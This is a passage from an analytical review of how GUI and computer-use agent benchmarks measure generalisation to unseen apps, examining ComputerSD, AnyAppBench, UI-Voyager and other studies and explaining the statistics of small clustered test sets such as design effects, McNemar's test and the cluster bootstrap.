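In the ARPO case, the combined score exaggerates a small improvement on untrained tasks. In the next case, the combined score rises while the held-out score falls. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on OSWorld-Verified: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general vision-language model, and EvoCUA-8B, a specialised computer-use agent. It used 222 tasks for training and held out the other 139, which make up two whole categories, Chrome and tasks that involve several apps.

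Their method, ComputerSD, adds step-by-step feedback to GRPO. After each action, a second model, the analyser, compares the screens before and after, scores the step and writes advice on what the agent should have done. The training software then checks how the advice would have changed the probability of each word the agent wrote. It uses those changes as an extra training signal, giving more weight to the ones that agree with the score. The analyser is not used in the final test.

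These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| | Combined (361) | Trained categories (222) | Held-out categories (139) | WindowsAgentArena (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, start | 33.8 | 40.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 |
| after GRPO | 37.9 | 48.2 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| after ComputerSD | 39.8 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 24.5 |
| EvoCUA-8B, start | 41.3 | 47.3 | 31.6 | 24.4 |
| after GRPO | 43.8 | 52.2 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
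| after ComputerSD | 47.9 | 55.7 | 35.4 | 27.8 |

The combined score is an average in which the trained categories have a weight of 222/361, or 61.5%, and the held-out ones 38.5%. For Qwen3-VL-8B:

- start: 0.615 × 40.5 + 0.385 × 23.0 = 33.8
- after GRPO: 0.615 × 48.2 + 0.385 × 21.6 = 38.0

The second result matches the reported 37.9 apart from rounding. The trained categories added 4.7 points to the overall score, and the held-out categories took away 0.5. The agent completed about 17 more tasks in the trained categories and about two fewer in the held-out ones. With these weights, each point gained in the trained categories can offset a loss of up to 1.6 points in the held-out categories in the overall score. A reader who saw only the rise from 33.8% to 37.9% would reasonably conclude that the agent had become better at using computers in general.

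The combined score also hides a larger gain on the held-out categories. ComputerSD beats GRPO on Qwen3-VL-8B by only 1.9 points overall, which seems modest for a method that needs a second model during training. It trails by 0.7 points on the trained categories but leads by 5.9 points, or about eight tasks, on the held-out ones.

Some of the paper's smaller experiments have only a combined score, but Du and colleagues still use one of them to discuss generalisation. When they replaced the gradual weighting with an all-or-nothing version, the score fell from 39.8% to 35.2%. They suggest the change "may overfit" and impair generalisation. A 12-point drop in the held-out score alone would produce this fall, and would be a failure to generalise. But a 7.5-point drop in the trained score alone would produce the same fall without any failure to generalise.

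### Did GRPO damage the untrained skills?

The held-out column is also easy to overinterpret. Du and colleagues say that GRPO degrades most of the out-of-distribution results, and three of the four did fall, but the drops were small. On the held-out categories, each model lost 1.4 points, or about two tasks out of 139. On WindowsAgentArena, a Windows benchmark, EvoCUA-8B lost 0.2 points, or a third of a task. Averaging three evaluation runs removes some of the random variation, but it can't show whether another training run, or another 139 tasks, would give the same result.

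The fourth result, by contrast, suggests that training on OSWorld did not damage the model's general skills. After GRPO, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 4.1 points, or about six tasks, on WindowsAgentArena, which uses a different operating system.

This gain isn't clear evidence of transfer to unseen apps either. About two-thirds of the tasks are adapted from OSWorld, according to *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), so the agent may have trained on the Linux versions of some of them. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports that 88 of the 154 tasks use LibreOffice, VS Code or the media player VLC, all of which were in the training categories. The six extra successes could easily come from familiar apps on an unfamiliar platform.

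So the held-out results are not good evidence of either damage or transfer from GRPO. The evidence of transfer from ComputerSD is stronger, because all four of its out-of-distribution scores rose, by five to eight tasks each. But none of these rises would be convincing alone, and they are not independent, since both models were evaluated on the same tests and each model's two results come from a single training run.

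### What the "in-domain" and held-out sets contain

According to its appendix, *ComputerSD* used the same 222 tasks for training and in-domain evaluation, although "in-domain" suggests new tasks of a familiar kind. An in-domain score of 48.2% therefore measures success on practised tasks and may partly reflect memorised solutions. D then combines the effects of practice on the exact task and practice in the app.

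With ComputerSD, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7.0 points on tasks it had practised and 4.5 on tasks it hadn't, so D is only 2.5, compared with 9.1 for GRPO. The two gains are even closer when measured in odds, which rose by 33% and 27%. Practice had a clearer advantage for EvoCUA-8B, whose odds rose by 40% on practised tasks and 19% on the others.

The analyser could have been another leak, because its advice might have carried knowledge of the held-out tasks into the agent if its developers had trained it on them. According to the appendix, they collected its training data on 222 training tasks, the same number as in the agent's training set, with eight attempts at each. Kimi K3, a much larger model, then labelled all 34,188 steps. The analyser's validation is less strict. It agreed with Kimi K3 on 85.3% of 341 held-out steps, but the researchers picked those steps at random, so the training data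 probably includes neighbouring steps from the same attempt for most of them. This matters little for the agent's test, because the analyser advised only on training tasks.

Only 46 of the 139 held-out tasks, the ones in Chrome, come close to testing the agent on an unseen app. *AnyAct* (2026) counts 198 tasks in seven single apps, and adding the 24 operating-system tasks gives the 222 used for training. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* counts 93 multi-app tasks among the remaining 139, which leaves 46 for Chrome. The multi-app tasks combine OSWorld's usual software, so many of them take place partly in LibreOffice or another app that the agent had trained on. The held-out score doesn't separate the Chrome tasks from the multi-app ones.

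The parallel-trends assumption is also doubtful because impossible tasks make up a larger share of the trained side. *AnyAct* lists 21 of them among the seven training apps, and OSWorld has 30 in total, so the held-out categories contain at most nine. An agent that became more willing to declare a task impossible would therefore gain more on the trained side, even if it had learned nothing about the apps. Going from recognising none of the 30 to recognising all of them would add between 3 and 13.5 points to D, depending on how many of the other nine are operating-system tasks. A real change would probably be much smaller, but ComputerSD's D on Qwen3-VL-8B is only 2.5 points, so even a partial change could account for much of it.

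Testing an agent on new tasks in practised apps would help separate practice on a task from practice in an app. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, include such tasks in their tests on MobileGym, a simulated phone with 20 apps. They held out five apps from training, then tested the agent on 165 new task templates in practised apps and 59 in the unseen apps. The agent hadn't trained on any of these templates, so a difference in gains between the two groups can't come from memorised tasks. Every version of the agent, including the untrained one, attempted the same instances. Scoring the training tasks as well would show how much practice on the exact task adds.

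Wu and colleagues' main table pools practised and unseen apps, and 74% of the templates come from practised apps. The best method raised success by about 14 points, averaged over three models. If every template counted equally, a gain of 19 points in practised apps and none in unseen ones would produce the same figure. Wu and colleagues also calculate the gains for each group separately, and those are the figures to use for any claim about unseen apps.

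## Keeping the task fixed and changing the app or its appearance

In an ordinary split, the seen and unseen apps come with different tasks, and the change-from-start comparison can only subtract the difference in difficulty. A matched design removes part of the problem by giving the agent the same task in several apps, with the same goal, starting state and success condition. For example, "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" succeeds in any clock app if an enabled alarm for that time exists at the end, however the agent created it and wherever the app stores it.

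Tran and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, AnyAppBench, on top of AndroidWorld. It covers ten categories of app, such as calendars, maps and music players, with ten task templates in each. Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new. The benchmark has 52 apps, 11 of them from AndroidWorld. Each app is paired with all ten templates in its category, which gives 520 pairs of task and app.

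Each pair had to pass four checks. The app had to support the goal, a program had to be able to check the same success condition, and the attempt had to run from start to finish in the shared test software. A person also had to be able to finish the task with the agents' six actions: tap, long press, swipe, type, press a key and wait. Tran and colleagues dropped apps with nearly identical interfaces. They also fixed the list of apps before testing any agent, so they couldn't favour apps in which agents happened to fail.

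### Are the new apps unfamiliar, or just harder?

Thirteen agents attempted each task three times. Tran and colleagues averaged the results within each app and then across apps, so every app has equal weight. Eleven of the agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the original AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points. The other two are hybrids in which a second model decides where to click. With them included, the average falls from 43.6% to 31.4%.

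These averages hide large differences between apps. A single agent's success rate typically has a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points across the new apps. GPT-5.1 created a contact and starred it in Google Contacts, but in Right Contact it typed the name and number and never saved them. Some of this spread is due to chance. The score for inherited templates in a contacts app comes from two templates with three attempts each, so a single attempt moves it by 17 points.

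Tran and colleagues conclude that a high AndroidWorld score doesn't show that an agent has learned the task, since agents often fail when only the interface changes. The drop would support this if the new apps were as easy to use as the original ones, but the design doesn't establish that they were. The human check showed only that each task was possible. The step limit is also set per template, not per app, so an app with deeper menus leaves fewer steps for recovering from a mistake.

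The results for general models make the difficulty explanation more plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has no known tuning to AndroidWorld's apps, yet its score dropped by 13.0 points on the inherited templates and 12.5 on the new ones, about the same as the average agent. Difficulty alone could cause this drop. The drop could also reflect a more general familiarity, if the original apps or similar ones are more common in the screenshots and web pages that such models learn from.

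The calendar results hint that familiarity matters, at least when two apps are very similar. Fossify Calendar is a fork of AndroidWorld's Simple Calendar Pro, built by other developers from the same code. On the inherited templates, the 13 agents averaged 44% in Fossify Calendar, compared with 36% in Simple Calendar Pro and 15% to 23% in the three other new calendar apps. Another possible explanation is that the design these two apps share is easier to use.

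With only 11 original apps, one easy app can shift the result. The paper's app inventory lists Clock as the original clock app, but Google Clock is the original in its results. Agents completed 74% of inherited tasks in Google Clock and 47% in Clock, so the size of the drop depends on which one counts as the original.

Tran and colleagues say they are not testing strict generalisation to unseen apps, because generally only the developers know what the proprietary and GUI-trained models were trained on. The 41 apps are new to the benchmark, but some may be familiar to some of the agents. A matched test measures how much success depends on the app. To find out whether that dependence comes from training, researchers would also have to run the same test on the starting model.

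### The case of UI Voyager-4B

One of the 13 agents has well-documented training on AndroidWorld. In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on more than 7,000 tasks made by changing details such as dates, quantities and files in AndroidWorld's templates. In the first stage, the model imitated successful attempts, initially by several Qwen3-VL models and later its own. In the second, the training software looked for screens where a failed attempt and a successful one diverged, and trained the model to take the successful action there. The agent scored 81.0% on new instances of AndroidWorld templates it had practised, averaged over 64 runs with random details.

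If this training tuned the agent to AndroidWorld, it should lose more than other agents when a practised task moves to a new app. The main results in AnyAppBench fit that prediction:

| Agent | Templates | Original apps (%) | New apps (%) | Drop (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI Voyager-4B | inherited | 53.9 | 28.6 | 25.3 | 53% |
| | new | 23.2 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 82% |
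| Gemini-3.1-Pro | inherited | 81.1 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 64% |
| | new | 79.0 | 58.9 | 20.1 | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | inherited | 20.7 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 86% |
| | new | 21.4 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 73% |
| Average of all 13 | inherited | 46.0 | 32.7 | 13.3 | 71% |
| | new | 45.2 | 31.4 | 13.8 | 69% |

In the original apps, the average agent did about equally well on inherited and new templates, but UI Voyager-4B did more than twice as well on the inherited ones. It succeeded mainly when both the template and the app were familiar, and its score fell by about half when either changed.

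The last two columns can give different impressions of the same agent. Tran and colleagues observe that models that do well on the original apps lose the most, which is true when the loss is measured in points. Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 29.0 points on inherited templates, while the much weaker GUI-Owl-7B lost 12.1. But Gemini kept 64% of its success and GUI-Owl kept 62%, so the change of app affected them about equally relative to where they started. The drop in points shows how many more tasks will fail, while the share kept is usually better for comparing agents that start at different levels. UI Voyager-4B stands out in both columns on inherited templates, where it kept the smallest share of its success of all 13 agents.

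The contrast disappears in the paper's appendix, though it would otherwise look like a clear case of tuning to a benchmark. The appendix gives success rates for each app, using the same division into inherited and new templates, but these don't average to the figures above, as they should. On inherited templates, UI Voyager-4B's per-app rates average about 58% in the original apps and 39% in the new ones. On new templates, they average about 30% and 11%, so the drop is about 19 points for both kinds of template. The average agent still drops by 12 to 15 points in the appendix, so the general finding holds. Two lists in the appendix also disagree about whether 14 of the 100 templates are inherited or new.

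A rough comparison with the starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, is more reliable. Tran and colleagues didn't test that model, but they tested the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, which has a similar score on AndroidWorld (47.6%, against 45.3% for the 4B model, in the results that Lin and colleagues compiled). On inherited templates, UI Voyager-4B beats Qwen3-VL-8B by 33 points in the original apps and by 11 in the new ones. With the appendix figures, the leads are 30 and 16 points. On new templates in new apps, the two agents score within four points of each other in both sets of figures.

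So the training probably taught UI Voyager-4B something about these tasks that it can use in other apps, but only a third to a half of its advantage remained when the app changed. This estimate comes from comparing one agent with a stand-in for its starting model. To settle the question, someone would have to run Qwen3-VL-4B and UI Voyager-4B on all 520 pairs and publish results that agree with each other.

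### Telling the agent what to do

If agents fail in a new app because they can't work out the steps, a list of steps should help. Tran and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction alone. They added the list to the prompts of five agents and compared matched attempts with and without it.

With the list, success rose from 37.8% to 40.9% in SMS, file managers, maps, contacts and clocks (a gain of 3.2 points before rounding), but fell from 18.3% to 14.8% in to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars. In 5,165 pairs of attempts across all ten categories, 402 attempts succeeded only with the list and 431 only without it, a net loss of 29 successes. In the first group of categories, the list helped more in the original apps than in the new ones, and the gap between them widened from 14.9 to 18.8 points. But the 95% interval for that change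 runs from −4.4 to +13.1 points, so the gap may not have widened at all.

Tran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that sub-goals specify what to do but not where to find each control. In the AndroidControl results, however, agents in unfamiliar apps were better at finding a described button than at deciding on the next step. The interpretation fits those results only if the sub-goals are too general to describe the next step, which they may well be, since the same list had to serve every app. The lists can also be wrong, and a longer prompt can make a small model perform worse. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 10.7 points in the second group of categories, while none of the other four agents changed significantly there. The experiment shows that this kind of help doesn't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out poor planning as a cause.

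Labels for the failed attempts don't reliably explain the failures either. Two AI judges sorted the same failures into six types, such as planning errors and clicks on the wrong element, but agreed on only 25.9% of cases, barely more than chance would produce. One judge attributed most failures to planning, and the other to clicking and problems carrying out actions.

### Different versions of one app

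Two calendar apps can differ in menus, wording, colours and more, so a matched test can't show which difference caused a failure. Researchers can narrow this down by changing one app while keeping its functions the same. Ordinary updates make such changes too. In TransBench, Lu and colleagues compared old and new versions of Android apps and found significant differences in 74.6% of screenshots. In the 20 pairs they examined closely, fewer than a third of the elements were unchanged.

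*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple apps whose appearance and contents researchers can change through a settings file. The paper tests seven agents on 15 short tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. An agent's success rate was fairly stable within one version but could vary widely between versions. Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4%. All versions run on the same code, so a longer route through the menus can't explain the difference.

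OpenApps changes more than appearance, however. Four versions alter the theme or font, and the others translate the contents into German, lengthen the descriptions, or add misleading or adversarial text. A lower score with misleading or adversarial text may show that the agent is easy to mislead rather than dependent on a familiar layout. The averages also leave out tasks that the agent failed in every version, which makes the differences between versions larger.

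### Do agents remember where to click?

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models depend on a familiar layout. It took 390 single steps from Mind2Web's saved web pages and rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, with new styles and shuffled buttons, at 70% zoom, and with smaller text. Each model received one screenshot and one instruction per step, and its click counted as correct if it landed inside the target. All three models were trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so differences between them come from later training.

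Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and the effect was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. The style changes had a significant effect in only one comparison, and the smaller text in none. But a test that reports only average accuracy would miss most of the changes in individual predictions, because gains offset losses. Across all models, instruction types and prompts, the style changes altered the outcome of 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%), almost the same share as zoom (15.5%). With the style changes, 378 clicks went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, a net loss of only 1.2 points. With zoom, 485 went from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right, a net loss of 5.2 points.

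Wang and colleagues also saw models click where the target had been before the zoom, and concluded that the models had memorised positions. These clicks are their best evidence of memorisation, but they don't report how many there were. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because a button at 70% zoom has only about half its original area, so even a model with no memory of positions would miss it more often. Shuffling the buttons should also hurt a model that relies on remembered positions, but the style variant that did this had little net effect. A cleaner test would move each target without resizing it, then count how many wrong clicks land on its old position.

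Rewording the instruction affected accuracy far more than changing the page did. When Wang and colleagues replaced "click the Submit button" with instructions such as "click the button above X", accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B dropping from 91.0% to 35.0%. These models can evidently match a name to a label but are worse at using the layout to find an element, which an agent may need to do in an app with unfamiliar labels.

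Training on altered pages didn't help. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, in this case equal to 0.042% of the model. With 6,500 altered examples, average accuracy on the unchanged pages went from 63.3% to 63.1%, and the loss from zooming stayed at 5 to 6 points. Three passes through about 25,000 examples lowered accuracy to 61.4%. Unaltered screenshots from other datasets didn't help either. Wang and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to this light form of training, because changing so little of the model may not be enough to replace what it learned from billions of words and images.

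Each test is a single click, so a failure can't come from bad planning or an earlier mistake. Like other offline scores, though, the results don't show how often an agent would fail a full task.

### Pop-ups, delays and other interruptions

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole tasks in normal and disturbed conditions. It has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups, slow loading, incoming calls and misleading labels. Seven agents each attempted every task three times in each condition, and a task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded.

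Every agent completed fewer tasks under disturbance, losing between 13.8% and 78.6% of its normal score. The choice of measure matters here too. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%. These drops are similar in percentage points (14.2 and 13.4), but Self-Operating Computer lost a sixth of its successes and WebVoyager lost over two-fifths. The largest relative loss, 78.6%, was for AppAgent, a phone agent that went from 14 completed tasks to 3.

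Changes to the look of the screen caused the smallest relative loss, 16.0%, and timing disturbances caused the largest, 35.3%. A test limited to colours and layouts would therefore miss some of the worst problems. Some of the loss may come from the limit of ten steps per attempt, since closing a pop-up uses a step. Human testers completed all the tasks they tried within ten steps, but they may have needed fewer steps to begin with.

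The language model GPT-5.5 judged success from a record of each attempt. It agreed with human judges in 94.4% of cases in a pilot study, but the remaining errors would matter when measuring small differences. The paired design isolates the effect of the disturbance on a given agent. It doesn't test transfer to another app, because the underlying site or app stays the same.

### Simulated apps

Researchers can control these changes less precisely in real apps. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, Yan, Shen and colleagues generate artificial apps in which they can alter any screen, icon or link. Each app is a tree of screens, and clicking an icon opens another screen. A typical task is to get from page 0 to page 6. The icons are uncommon and have random names, so a model can't rely on knowing that a magnifying glass means search.

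The main app has five branches. Yan and colleagues used two for supervised fine-tuning and two for reinforcement learning, and held out the fifth. They compared imitation alone with two forms of RL that came after it. Single-turn RL rewards each click along a recorded route. Multi-turn RL lets the model find its own way and rewards it only if it arrives. These are the overall offline scores, in percent:

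| Test | SFT | Single-turn RL | Multi-turn RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar distribution | 98.9 | 97.6 | 67.3 |
| Held-out branch | 55.5 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| with icons moved | 36.2 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| with extra icons | 41.2 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| with new icon images | 32.9 | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| with new icon names | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.7 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises and RL generalises. The gain of almost 8 points on the held-out branch supports this to some extent, but the RL models had also trained in two more branches. A fair comparison would give the SFT model demonstrations from those branches too. The gap between familiar and held-out scores nearly disappears under multi-turn RL, but this is misleading because it comes mostly from a 32-point fall in the familiar score. In live navigation, the SFT model reached the target on 14.3% of first attempts and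 the RL models on 17.2% and 17.5%, so the benefit of RL was only about 3 points.

The held-out branch wasn't entirely unseen either, because the SFT data included single clicks from every branch to teach the model which icon leads where. The researchers held out only the longer routes, so the test measures whether a model can combine familiar clicks in a new order. When they replaced the icon images or names, which is closer to what happens in a new app, RL's advantage shrank to between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

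The simulation gives stronger evidence about remembered positions than the zoom test, because only the icons' positions change. When the icons moved, multi-turn RL's accuracy on longer routes fell from 52.4% to 20.7%, while its accuracy on single clicks stayed at about 70%. With new images, accuracy on the longer routes was even lower, at 7.5%. Icon positions clearly affected these models' accuracy, but icon appearance affected it more. Real agents may depend less on memory, since most real icons keep their meanings across apps.

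Yan and colleagues also trained the models further on 24,000 examples from real interfaces and tested them on AndroidWorld. The models ranked in the same order as in the simulation. The multi-turn RL model completed 18 of 116 tasks (15.5%), the second-ranked model 17 (14.7%) and the SFT model 15 (12.9%), while a model trained without the simulation completed 14. Differences of one to four tasks are too small to show that the ranking carries over to real apps.

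## How much a handful of held-out apps can prove

Gu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their agent's success rate on unseen apps by 8.3 points. The test set has 48 task instances, so the gain amounts to four more successes. All 48 come from five apps, so for a claim about new apps in general, the sample size is five.

The five apps also count very unequally. Each template appears three times, with different random details, so an app's weight depends on how many templates it has:

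| App | Templates | Instances | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Recorder | 1 | 3 | 6.25% |
| Clock | 1 | 3 | 6.25% |
| OsmAnd | 2 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Tasks | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Broccoli | 8 | 24 | 50% |

Broccoli, a recipe app, makes up half the score. An agent that went from failing every Clock and Audio Recorder task to completing all of them would gain 12.5 points overall, the same as an agent that improved by 25 points in Broccoli alone. A common measure of this imbalance is 1 divided by the sum of the apps' squared shares of the score. Here that is 1/0.336, or about 3, which means that, as a sample of apps, these five are equivalent to about three apps of equal weight.

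### Three sources of chance

A score on unseen apps depends on which apps the developer happened to hold out, which tasks the test includes in each app, and how each attempt happened to go. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of a score from the last two sources and point out that the same step applies again one level up. With apps as the top level, the formula is:

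Var(score) = V_app / a + V_task / (a × t) + V_run / (a × t × k)

Here *a* is the number of apps, *t* the number of task templates per app and *k* the number of runs per template. V_app is the variance of the true success rate between apps, and V_task is the variance between templates within an app. V_run is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success on a given template. The formula assumes that apps and templates are random draws and that every app has the same number of templates. The square root of the measured score's variance is its standard error, the typical distance between that score and the true average.

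The number of apps divides all three terms, but the number of runs divides only the last, so more runs can't remove the uncertainty about untested apps. Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the same effect for tasks instead of apps, using 20 simulated tasks with 20 attempts at each. Wrongly treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which keeps shrinking as attempts are added. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, and most of it remains however often the agent repeats the same 20 tasks.

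Published results give rough values for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time:

- **V_run is about 0.11.** Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and 0.015² × 500 is about 0.11.
- **V_app is about 0.04.** The typical standard deviation of 20 to 37 points that Tran and colleagues found across new apps is partly noise, so the low end is the safer choice, and 0.20² is 0.04.
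- **V_task is then about 0.06.** Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so the three variances must add up to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

If all 48 attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.21/48), or 6.6 points. With the rough values above and the actual weights of the five apps (0.336 in place of 1/a), it is 14 points, so a 95% interval around a score of 30% would run from about 3% to 57%. The choice of apps alone would give a standard error of 11.6 points, and more attempts in the same apps, in the same proportions, would not reduce that part.

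### What an extra attempt is worth

Survey statisticians express the same problem as a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of attempts per app, and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same app. If *r* is 0, the app makes no difference and every attempt counts as an independent observation. If *r* is 1, all attempts in an app succeed or fail together, so each app provides only one observation. *r* is an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups (here, apps), so the rough values above give 0.04/0.21, or about 0.2. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting such a correlation for agents, with tasks as the groups, to separate differences in task difficulty from inconsistent behaviour.

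*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) notes that the formula assumes groups of equal size. When sizes differ, *m* becomes the average weighted by size, which is 16.1 for these five apps. The design effect is then 1 + 15.1 × 0.2, or about 4, so the 48 attempts carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Ten times as many attempts in the same proportions would raise that to only about 15.

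(A design effect of 4 doubles the standard error to about 13 points. The earlier figure of 14 is slightly higher because it also allows for the three attempts at each template being more alike than other attempts in the same app.)

Such corrections can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied one to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Because questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, grouping them by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Ignoring the groups would have made the score look three times as precise as it was.

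### What the three seeds measure

Gu and colleagues report a standard deviation over three evaluation seeds. This reflects differences in task details between seeds and the randomness of individual attempts. But every seed uses the same five apps, 16 templates and trained model. If Broccoli happens to suit the agent, it raises the score under all three seeds, and the spread stays small.

The spread is also only a rough estimate of the noise it does cover, because it is calculated from just three numbers. On the full set of 116 templates, Gu and colleagues report a spread of 2.5 points for one of their trained agents and 8.2 for another.

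Individual results can change between runs even when the total is stable. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran computer-use agents twice on the same 278 tasks, and no agent's total moved by more than 1.4 points. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, passed exactly 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of its tasks had a different outcome in the second run. The changes cancelled out because there were many tasks, and they would cancel less well with 48 attempts. By the estimate of V_run above, randomness in the attempts alone gives a score on 48 instances a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

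Repeating an evaluation with different seeds also can't show how much results vary between training runs. Two runs with the same settings can produce different agents, because the model makes different attempts and learns from them. Gu and colleagues trained a second agent with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and it also gained 8.3 points on unseen apps. This makes it somewhat less likely that the first result was due to one lucky training run. But both agents were tested on the same apps, so a favourable choice of apps would have helped both.

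An interval is easier to interpret when the paper states what the interval covers. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for one agent's score with the tasks held fixed, and warns that the interval doesn't predict the result of a new complete run. A result on unseen apps could include a similar note, such as "three evaluation seeds, one trained model, five fixed apps".

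### Counting tasks equally or apps equally

Because the five apps differ so much in size, the verdict can depend on how the developer averages them. The scores in this table are invented, but the numbers of instances are those of the real test set:

| App | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Recorder | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Clock | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| OsmAnd | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
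| Tasks | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Broccoli | 4 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average, each task equal | 29.2% | 37.5% |
| Average, each app equal | 43.3% | 32.5% |

Training raised success by 8.3 points when every task counted equally, the same gain as in the real experiment, but lowered it by 10.8 points when every app counted equally. The agent improved a great deal in Broccoli, did slightly worse in three apps and stayed level in the fifth.

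The app-weighted average is better suited to a claim about new apps because it treats each app as one example. But it gives Clock a fifth of the score based on three attempts at a single template. With the rough variances above, the app-weighted average has a standard error of 13.8 points, almost the same as the 14 points for the task-weighted average, because equal weights reduce Broccoli's influence but add noise from the small apps.

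The better solution is to give every app a similar number of templates from the start. Tran and colleagues use ten per app, so the two averages agree as long as every template gets the same number of valid runs. If a test set is already lopsided, the developer can publish both averages and the counts for each app. Readers would then see from the counts that the gain in this example came from a single app.

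### Comparing the same tasks before and after

Most of the 14-point standard error comes from some apps and tasks being harder than others. In a before-and-after comparison, much of this variation cancels out because both models are tested on the same tasks. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each task and computing the standard error from those differences. By his formula, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the comparison if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

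The standard paired method for pass-or-fail results is McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks that went from failure to success with the number that went the other way and ignores tasks whose outcome stayed the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) applies it to OSWorld, counting a task as a success only if the agent solves it in all three runs. The paper also uses a Wilcoxon test on the number of successes per task, which can detect smaller changes. With clearer instructions, the model Kimi solved a net nine more tasks in all three runs. That increase was not statistically significant, but the increase in successes per task was.

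In the unseen-app result, gains exceed losses by four (b − c = 4). The strongest evidence for an improvement would be four gains and no losses. If training had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and all four would go the same way with a probability of 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. With eight gains and four losses, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 39%. So even if the 48 instances were independent, no combination of gains and losses that produces the 8.3-point difference could reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

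The common shortcut for McNemar's test, (b − c)²/(b + c), wrongly suggests significance here, because four gains and no losses give 4.0, just above the 3.84 threshold. The shortcut works for hundreds of tasks, but four changes are too few for it, and the exact calculation is just as easy.

Pairing removes differences in difficulty between apps, but not differences in how much the agent improves in each, so the uncertainty in a claim about new apps depends on how much the gains vary. Milletarì and Kundu compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning in five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. The agents call software tools instead of using a screen, but the arithmetic is the same. The starting scores range from 45.7% to 64.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. The gains are 9.3, 8.6, 8.8, 3.9 and 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

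Treating the five gains as five observations gives an average of 9.0 points and a standard error of 1.7. With so few observations, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 4.3 to 13.7 points. Five groups can therefore support a claim of improvement if the gains are consistent and each group has enough tasks to measure its gain well. The interval assumes that gains follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with five numbers. Three attempts each on Clock and Audio Recorder are also far too few to measure gains that precisely.

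### Resampling whole apps

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the variance. For the unseen-app test, the analyst draws five apps at random with replacement, so some apps may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst includes all the before-and-after results for each app drawn, calculates the gain for this sample, and repeats the process about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gains is the interval.

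Tran and colleagues applied this method to their lists of sub-goals. Across 2,285 pairs of attempts in the five categories where the lists helped, 265 attempts succeeded only with the list and 193 only without it. That is a gain of 3.2 points, with an interval of about 1.3 to 5.0 if the pairs are treated as independent. Resampling 115 groups, each containing one agent's attempts in one app, widened the interval to 0.3 to 6.1. Even that may be too narrow, because the five agents' 115 groups cover only 23 apps, and an app with a helpful layout may help all five agents.

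The same analysis shows how much precision depends on the number of apps. The interval for the gain is 5.8 points wide for the new apps alone and 16.8 points wide for the original AndroidWorld apps, of which these categories contain only five or six.

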